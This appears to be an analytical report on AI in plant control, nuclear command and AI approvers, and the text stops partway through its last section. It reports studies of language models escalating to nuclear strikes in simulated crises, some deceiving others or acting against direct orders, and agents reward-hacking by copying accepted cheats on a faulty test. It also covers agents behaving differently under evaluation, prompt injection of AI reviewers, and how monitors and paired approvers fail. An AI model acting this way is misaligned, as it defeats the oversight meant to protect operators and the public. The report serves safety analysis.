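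Staff at Yokkaichi say they can simply return to normal control as a fallback, but that required operators to adjust the two valves by hand. After several years of AI control, fewer operators will have recent practice, which weakens the fallback. The plant would be safer if operators regularly adjusted the valves by hand for a shift, even if this used more steam.

Sha also required that the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple one. A program that only outputs two valve settings easily meets this condition, but an AI agent that can log in to the plant's computers might not, because it could change the monitor's limit or the program that enforces it.

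Finally, a monitor protects only against the dangers that its designers listed. People at both Google and Yokkaichi said the AI had found methods no operator would have tried, such as making the cooling water colder than usual in winter. Those methods were improvements, but a controller that searches hard for savings may also find a harmful method that breaks none of the written limits.

### The guidance of December 2025

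In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published the most detailed official guidance on AI in operational technology. Their firmest advice is that large language models, which can produce plausible but false statements, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". At a tank farm, a language model might summarise the week's alarms, but it should not decide whether a high-level alarm is real.

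The agencies also want plants to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access to the plant's network. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no existing connection to the valves. This arrangement suits an advisory system like Evonik's. A cloud-based controller like Google's cannot fully comply because it has to send commands into the plant, so the site's security depends heavily on checking each command locally.

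The agencies advise limiting AI control without a human in the loop partly because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. In the tank example, even with a perfect sensor, an operator who saw the level pass 9.75 metres at full flow would have three minutes to begin closing the valve. An operator watching several other tanks could easily miss that. Where the AI changes the control logic itself, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in.

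Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before the plant stops using it, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. CISA also wants them to:

- keep the power to disable AI features that vendors build into equipment;
- log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines;
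- train staff to check its output by other means, including separate sensors and their own senses.

The agencies expect that as plants gain experience, they may move from fixed safety thresholds towards software that detects unusual patterns. Such software may catch faults that a simple threshold would miss. But unlike with the 9.75-metre limit, nobody can work out on paper when the software will act, so plants would do better to add it to their fixed limits than to replace them.

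CISA states that all actions under the document are voluntary. The agencies also note that international AI standards mostly concern office computing, so an owner who wanted binding technical rules would have found few.

### Proposals for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have been slower to accept AI, and the research they have commissioned focuses on how to show that it is safe. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation paid the safety consultancy Adelard to study the question. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the two basic obstacles are that AI systems usually lack a precise specification of what they should do and that how they reach decisions is hard to follow. Engineers therefore struggle to list what could go wrong, and testing can cover only part of it.

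Adelard is especially doubtful about systems that keep learning while they operate. To approve one, a regulator would need evidence that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The consultancy therefore mostly considers systems that finish learning before installation. Google's engineers, by contrast, saw their cooling system's ability to improve with new data as one of its main attractions. A run-time monitor eases this conflict somewhat because its limit holds however the AI changes, but only for the dangers the monitor covers.

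Adelard recommends assessing the whole system of people, equipment and software before assessing the AI component. It also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. Even a plant that has decided not to use AI could then buy safety software from two suppliers and get the same mistakes in both products, because the same model wrote code for each.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, proposes confining a learning controller to a few known inputs and outputs, testing it for that one job, and having conventional backup systems deal with the consequences if it fails. The plant's safety case would then rest on the conventional systems, which would avoid the need to prove that the AI is safe. Bye's example is a learning controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry. The nuclear industry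 has been wary of even ordinary digital equipment in emergency shutdown systems, and Bye does not think the industry is ready for AI there.

Language models are further from acceptance. Bye notes that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

In a July 2026 talk, *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*, Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze (2026) of the company Transmutex described a stricter arrangement. They drew on their work at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, and at nuclear fuel facilities. Only a deterministic safety layer, which always responds in the same way to the same conditions, would have enforcement power. The AI would work much more slowly than the machine can react. Software would simulate each action the AI proposed, and the safety layer would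 have to approve it before it reached the plant. The AI would begin as an adviser and gain more freedom only as evidence accumulated.

Slowing the AI down is a sensible precaution that the chemical industry could copy, because it gives the monitor and the operators more time. The simulated check adds less protection if the AI learned in the same simulator. If the simulator underestimates how fast a tank fills, the AI will learn to close the valve too late, and the simulated check will approve the late command. The safety layer needs limits from another source, such as measurements of the real equipment. The talk's abstract gives no test results, so the design remains a proposal.

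Bye expects human oversight to remain necessary at ordinary plants but doubts that people can provide it indefinitely just by watching. Operators who only monitor may lose the ability to intervene. Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea", which is to have a language model deliberately mix good and bad advice so that operators have to stay alert. This would at least show how often they accept bad advice, but it would be much safer to try in a simulator than in a working control room.

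### European duties from December 2027

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law. The version adopted in 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against intruders. Bye asks of this law, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" The question applies to a control room whose operators do not understand why the AI moved a valve.

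These duties may not cover some of the AI systems discussed here. The list of infrastructure does not include petrol depots or chemical plants, although separate rules for AI in regulated products may cover some of their equipment. An explanatory passage in the Act also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. That description clearly covers an AI fire alarm, but it may not cover an AI controller that runs the ordinary process, even if the controller's failure could cause a fire.

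The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Those for infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

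## AI in nuclear command and the promise of human control

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so nuclear arsenals fall outside it. For these, governments have mostly offered a promise that a person will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The United States, Britain, France and China have each accepted some version of it. But the promise mainly concerns that decision, and most of the military AI reported so far handles the information that reaches the person making it.

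### The decision and the systems around it

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) explains how American doctrine distinguishes authority over nuclear operations from the means of exercising it. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's authority over nuclear operations, exercised through an established chain of command. It includes managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out an attack or stop one. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, procedures and people used to do this. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them.

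In an attack, a satellite might detect the heat of a missile launch, and a radar might then pick up the missile. Officers would assess the warning, and advisers would brief the president, who would decide. An order would then go out to crews, who would check that it was genuine before acting on it. The president's decision is one step in this sequence. If the plan is to launch before enemy missiles land, all the steps have to fit into minutes.

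No government has publicly reported giving AI the authority to make nuclear decisions. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or formal decision procedures. That March, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that humans would keep the authority to decide. AI used this way would advise decision-makers, but it could also leave them less time to think.

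*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Missile warning is usually counted as part of NC3, so these projects come close to the direct integration that Shanahan had seen no sign of.

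Experts disagree about how quickly militaries are adding AI to nuclear command. In a June 2026 interview, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear AI was a lower priority for the Pentagon than its other concerns. Three months later, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI to both their conventional and nuclear command systems. The accounts differ partly because Kimball was also writing about conventional forces, where AI has spread much faster. But even if nuclear systems adopt AI slowly, it can still affect nuclear decisions that rely on intelligence from conventional systems that use it.

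### What governments have promised

The United States first formally committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes the review's promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States used similar words in a paper for the United Nations that year, but did not mention AI.

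The word "informing" matters because, read strictly, it would put a person between the warning software and the president as well as between the president and the missile. Later commitments are narrower. A draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI had the same language about informing and executing, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover the information used to make that decision.

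The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 110 countries voted for it. The United States and Russia voted against it, although US policy already promised much of what the resolution asked for.

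| Commitment | What it requires | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| US policy review, 2022 | The armed forces follow it until a president changes it | Only what the government publishes |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Nothing in law | Nothing |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Nothing in law | Nothing |
| US defence act for 2025 | States a policy but sets no penalty | Congress can question officials and see secret documents |
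| UN resolution, 2025 | Nothing, because it is a recommendation | Nothing |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | No published terms | Nothing so far |

A promise of human control would be hard to verify even if governments wanted it verified. Satellites can count missile silos, but a command system's software looks the same from outside whether or not it requires a person's approval. Nuclear states are unlikely to show rivals how they transmit orders, and a state that did allow inspections could change the software after the inspectors left.

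States also have not agreed on what an inspector would look for. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states do not share definitions of "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "meaningful human control". A state could truthfully say that it kept a human in the loop even if an officer had only thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

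Even so, most governments will probably keep the promise, because no leader has an obvious reason to give up the power to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this argument, which is persuasive for ordinary times. It is weaker for a country that fears a first strike could kill its leaders or destroy its missiles before anyone can respond, because automation would offer a way to guarantee retaliation. Even where the promise is kept, Shanahan warns that merely believing a rival is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising, and a promise nobody can check does little to remove that belief.

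### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In September 2026, experts from an unofficial US-China dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. One side could then have minutes to work out whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A week later, at a White House summit, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and President Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

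The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be the most useful result of the year, because a quick and credible denial might help a government that has just found an intruder in its command network, while a promise of human control does not.

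Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always be involved. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons. This agreement covers more kinds of operation than the 2024 one, but its requirement seems weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

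As of early December 2026, the 2024 understanding was still the two governments' position on AI in nuclear command. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the new agreement would work. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Unofficial work also continued. In November, NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported that it had led former senior officials to Beijing for talks on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use.

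### Shanahan's warning about belief

In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (11 September 2026), Shanahan argued that the most serious risks may come from AI speeding up decisions, shaping what commanders believe, and increasingly acting on its own in the world, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

His 2025 article describes how this could happen. An AI model in an ordinary intelligence system makes a small error. A second system uses the result, and an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise both. By the time the assessment reaches a presidential adviser, AI's part in it may no longer be apparent. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A rival could exploit these weaknesses by planting false information in sources the models use.

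A week after the speech, CNN reported a very similar case. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to prepare an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces got ready to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war".

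Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that people were supervising the model directly at the time. An analyst wrote the report, and officers prepared the operation, so humans were involved throughout by Bessent's standard. Biddle goes too far in saying that the incident could have led to human extinction. Several more decisions would have to follow the boarding of a ship before a nuclear war began, and RAND's researchers thought that even launching every warhead would probably leave survivors. The error was also caught in time, but the public accounts omit the detail other commands would most need, which is how it was caught.

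Bad intelligence misled governments long before AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may be no different from before. But language models produce confident, well-written text whether or not the facts behind it are sound, so readers lose one of the usual signs of a weak report. They also let one analyst write many more reports than colleagues can check. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly warn that current systems could worsen people's blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

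### What a lock cannot protect

The coded lock and the two-person rule test whether an order is genuine, but not whether the reason for it is true. If an American president wrongly believed that missiles were on their way, the president could send a valid order. The crew would find it authentic, both officers would agree, and the locks would open, with every safeguard working as designed.

The chain of command also has weaker safeguards at the top than at the bottom. It takes two officers to launch a Minuteman missile, but a president can order the launch without anyone else's consent. An error that misleads only the president may therefore be enough to cause a launch.

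Keeping AI away from the weapons, codes and launch circuits is still necessary, because an AI system with access to them could cause a launch without misleading anyone. But the person who holds the code also needs evidence that did not all pass through the same software. American warning officers look for confirmation from heat-detecting satellites and radar, because few faults would affect both. If one AI model merges the readings into a single assessment, an error in the model affects everything the officer sees. It would be safer to let the model comment on the readings while officers continue to see those from each type of sensor separately.

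Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. Disclosure wouldn't identify the errors in a report, but with it the officers preparing to board the ship would at least have known which report to check first. It also takes almost no effort.

Kimball goes further. He suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, and he wants countries to give up plans that depend on launching quickly. The second proposal would help the person making the decision more, because advisers who have a day can question a false report in several ways, but in ten minutes they can do little more than relay it.

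### The case for AI in warning systems

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search that found several hundred works published since 2022, which took a mostly negative view of AI in nuclear operations. The count excluded articles giving the American military's opinion, so it left out many likely supporters. The critics have paid too little attention to how poorly existing warning systems have sometimes performed.

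On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, though he could not be certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had detected none. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

Agahi describes several ways AI might prevent a false alarm like this. Software can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate how likely it is to be a missile, or compare its infrared signature with those of earlier launches. It can also look for unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment, a cause of several past false alarms. These are narrow tasks with measurable results, unlike asking a chatbot what a ship is carrying. But Petrov's best argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, came from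 his understanding of politics and strategy. Agahi notes that an AI system may lack that kind of context.

Fewer false alarms are a clear benefit as long as officers examine the remaining ones just as carefully. The figures in this example are invented:

| | No AI filter | AI filter, officers equally careful | AI filter, officers trust it too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching officers each year | 10 | 1 | 1 |
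| Chance that officers believe each one | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| A false alarm is believed about once in | 10 years | 100 years | 10 years |

If the officers become ten times more likely to believe an alarm, the filter's whole benefit disappears. This is an example of Sagan's overcompensation, and it is tempting because some extra trust is justified. Suppose a real attack came once in 1,000 years. Without the filter, about one alarm in 10,000 would be genuine. With it, about one in 1,000 would be, so nearly every alarm would still be false. Officers would need regular practice with realistic false alarms, because the filter would let few real ones through.

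A filter can also discard signals from a real missile, particularly one unlike those in its training data. How much this matters depends on the country's forces. A country with missile submarines safely at sea can still retaliate after a missed warning, so it should prefer a filter that rejects doubtful signals. A country whose missiles are all in vulnerable silos will want a filter that passes doubtful signals on, and it will also have the least time to check them.

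On balance, there is a good case for using AI to screen sensor data, provided officers can see the original readings and the software cannot raise the alert level by itself. The case for using AI to interpret an enemy's intentions is much weaker, because it has no past nuclear attacks between nuclear powers to learn from.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues set up a game with eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of one model. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three scenarios, which began with calm, an invasion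 or a cyberattack.

All five models escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They were the first systematic sign that models that seem peaceful in conversation may escalate conflicts in a game.

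Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), with 14,400 simulations across 12 models. They put AI agents under pressure in situations where being helpful conflicted with being harmless or honest. Some agents took catastrophic actions, including nuclear strikes, and some deceived others, all without being told to. Some took catastrophic actions even against direct orders. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous, so the problem may not go away as models become more capable.

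In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of them, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because a real attack warning leaves little time to decide.

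If the games count as independent, 20 out of 21 is enough to show that these models usually resort to nuclear weapons in this game, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do in a real crisis. The models knew only what the designers told them, nobody died, and the rules offered nuclear weapons as one move among many. A model may also have recognised the situation as a game or a story and escalated because restraint would make a dull ending. More runs would not solve this, so Xu's thousands of simulations have the same limitation as Payne's 21.

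AI Frontiers objects that such studies are hypothetical because governments will not let a language model decide on a nuclear strike. It expects AI to raise the risk of war in other ways, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The objection is a fair reason not to treat the results as forecasts, but a model that recommends escalation in a game might also recommend it when a general asks for options.

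None of the three experiments tested whether the general would agree. To test Shanahan's concern, researchers would have to give experienced officers an AI adviser in a simulated crisis, plant errors in some of its reports, and compare the officers' decisions with those of a group without the adviser. They could then vary how long the officers had to decide, and check whether seeing the original sensor readings helped them notice the errors.

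## Whether a second AI can stand in for the second person

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released by CISA and five partner agencies on 1 May 2026, comes close to a two-person rule for software. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It recommends that several agents agree before one of them takes an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve high-stakes actions. An owner short of staff may be tempted to drop the person and keep the second agent.

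### What the guidance lets an agent do

The agencies mainly advise giving an agent as little power as its task needs. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never to give them broad access to critical systems. That seems slightly inconsistent with their rules for high-stakes actions, but those rules are presumably for owners who go further than the agencies advise. The guidance was written for office computing, so it applies to valves and locks only by analogy.

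One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches and can write to every part of a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. An agent that could install patches but not change logs would have only applied the patch. Similarly, an agent that schedules deliveries to a tank farm does not need permission to change alarm limits.

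Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise an agent that wrongly judged an action to be routine would also skip the check meant to catch the mistake. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and they should stop and call a person when they are uncertain. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on minimum permissions and on human approval for high-impact actions.

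### What the second person supplies

The American rule for nuclear weapons requires the second person to have a clearance, a current certificate and enough knowledge of the task to detect a wrong act. An AI approver could do well on the knowledge requirement, since it can read every line of a long request without getting bored.

Certification is harder because a supplier can replace a model overnight, whereas a person usually changes little in the month after an evaluation. A certificate for an AI approver should therefore cover one fixed version, and the owner should repeat the tests after every update. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which weakens any test. An AI approver has one advantage here, because its owner can test it on thousands of invented unsafe requests, far more than any person would sit through.

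An approver also has to resist manipulation. Language models can mistake text in a document for instructions, so whoever writes a request may be able to influence the model that reviews it. People can be deceived or threatened too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them.

The rule's other, unwritten requirement is that the second person must be able to reach a different judgement, as Vasily Arkhipov did aboard the B-59. Even a well-qualified second approver adds nothing if they always agree with the first.

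### How often two models make the same mistake

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 5% of unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, 25 of every 10,000 unsafe requests get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the requests that the first missed, 300 get past both. Adding the second reviewer then reduces the number of missed requests by 40% instead of 95%.

The 60% is an assumption, but researchers have measured something close to it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 language models judge whether fixed claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. This is the same kind of error as two reviewers approving the same unsafe request. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss is:

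p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. For the models' written answers, ρ averaged about 0.25. If each reviewer misses 5% of cases, both miss 0.0025 + 0.25 × 0.0475, or about 1.4%. The second reviewer therefore misses about 29% of what the first missed, which is a better-supported figure than 60%.

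| Errors of the two reviewers | Second misses this share of the first's misses | Both miss, per 10,000 unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 25 |
| Correlation of 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 29% | 144 |
| Correlation of 0.39 (Kohli, below) | 42% | 210 |
| The assumed 60% | 60% | 300 |

Even at the lower measured correlation, a joint miss is nearly six times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. The figures are rough, because the models were judging facts rather than commands and were wrong far more than 5% of the time. A correlation measured among common errors may not hold for rare ones.

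Another 60% figure often appears in discussions of this subject, but it measures something else. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. This figure can't be used in the example, because a reviewer can get an unsafe request wrong in only one way, by approving it. More worryingly, they also found that accurate models made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had built them. Better reviewers would therefore each miss fewer unsafe requests, but the requests they miss may overlap more.

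Buying the two reviewers from different companies may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In one of Gorbett's comparisons, based on the models' internal states instead of their answers, using different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the same states. Each reviewer's accuracy mattered more than its family.

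### Larger panels of models

Adding more reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree.

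The reliability of a panel of AI reviewers depends largely on how it combines their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. A rule that lets any reviewer block a release can act on a single correct objection that a majority would have overruled. It also produces more false refusals, but these are usually tolerable at a fuel depot.

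Even if every model can veto an action, a mistake they all make can still get through. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%, twice as many as a standard model of correlated errors predicts. Some of the official answers may be wrong, but the pattern fits the beta-factor model, in which adding copies does not remove shared failures.

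AI reviewers are especially likely to share confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with a program that only gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When that program was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its error 96% of the time, against about 50% if their errors had been independent. A plant that sent a request to its second reviewer only when the first was in doubt would save money but let through the first reviewer's confident errors, which matter most.

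More encouraging evidence comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, nearly four times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. In the original experiment, programs written by humans failed together ten times as often as expected. Taking a majority vote among three of the AI-written programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, and most groups of three never failed.

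*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors planted in documents and programs. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a stronger model from another company found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. Two reviews by the stronger model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's skill rather than from using two different models. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that different models seldom raised the same false alarms in security logs. It did not compare which attacks they missed, although misses are an approver's most dangerous errors.

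An owner can measure how often a particular pair of reviewers miss the same unsafe requests, rather than rely on any of these averages. If both examine the same 1,000 invented unsafe requests and each misses 50, they would share two or three misses if their errors were independent and 30 under the 60% assumption, a difference that is easy to see. The test cannot cover dangers that nobody thought to invent.

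### Two reviewers and one gauge

Two different models will still fail together if they read the same false data. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must agree and three of them depend on one out-of-date reading, the count is one. They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this count if the required number of approvals stays the same, because a larger pool only adds more groups of three that could share a source.

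They tested the idea only in simulations, but Buncefield is a real example. Five AI reviewers of different makes, all reading the stuck gauge, would have let the petrol keep flowing. Even two copies of one model could have noticed the conflict if one had read the gauge and the other the volume arriving by pipeline. If an owner can have only one kind of variety, different measurements are more useful than different models.

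### An approved cheat spreads

The studies above mostly look at models working separately, but agents in a team can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and only a forbidden cheat could pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

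When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests was accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

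Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is some of the best evidence that an AI can detect a violation it has been told to look for. But 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected", the record still showed the agents a method that worked.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents where no agent's work carried a label, cheating reached 30% after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. Warnings helped much less after the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

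The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so one good result is not enough reason to choose a model as the approver.

The experiments used only programming problems and tested the agents doing the work, not whether a reviewer becomes lax after seeing lax approvals. But the pattern resembles the company-approved shortcuts at Tokaimura. A faulty interlock that blocks legitimate work could put an AI agent under much the same pressure as Vaid's faulty test did.

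The results suggest some easy precautions. An approver should begin each request in a new conversation, without a list of what others have approved. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Owners should also keep other agents from seeing rejected requests, and fix a faulty check quickly instead of relying on the rule against evading it.

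### Tired, habitual and deferential people

Human approvers also have serious weaknesses. If an agent sends 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is unsafe, the approver sees an unsafe one about every 50 days. After seven weeks of harmless requests, many people will approve the next request out of habit. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator who receives an unsafe but plausible recommendation from an AI assistant. The operator, short of time and worn out by alarms, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The case combines fatigue with the deference to machines that Shanahan worries about in military intelligence.

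Even so, a mediocre human approver can be more useful than a good second AI. In the example, the second AI misses about 29% of what the first missed. A tired person who misses a quarter of unsafe requests would do slightly better, if their mistakes were independent of the first AI's. People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli's measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes for people, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people.

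That advantage disappears if the person sees the AI's approval first and trusts it. If the person approves 60% of the AI's mistakes, the joint miss rate returns to 3%. The person should therefore judge the request before seeing the AI's answer, using a separate reading. Sagan's warning about shirking also applies, since each approver may leave the careful checking to the other.

A sensible arrangement is to have an AI reviewer screen every command and, like a second custodian, give it only the power to refuse. A person is asked only about the few commands that could release a large amount of energy or hazardous material. That person then sees a handful of requests a day and can give each one proper attention.

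### Software permissions or physical separation

All of this assumes that an agent asks for approval. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no defenders present.

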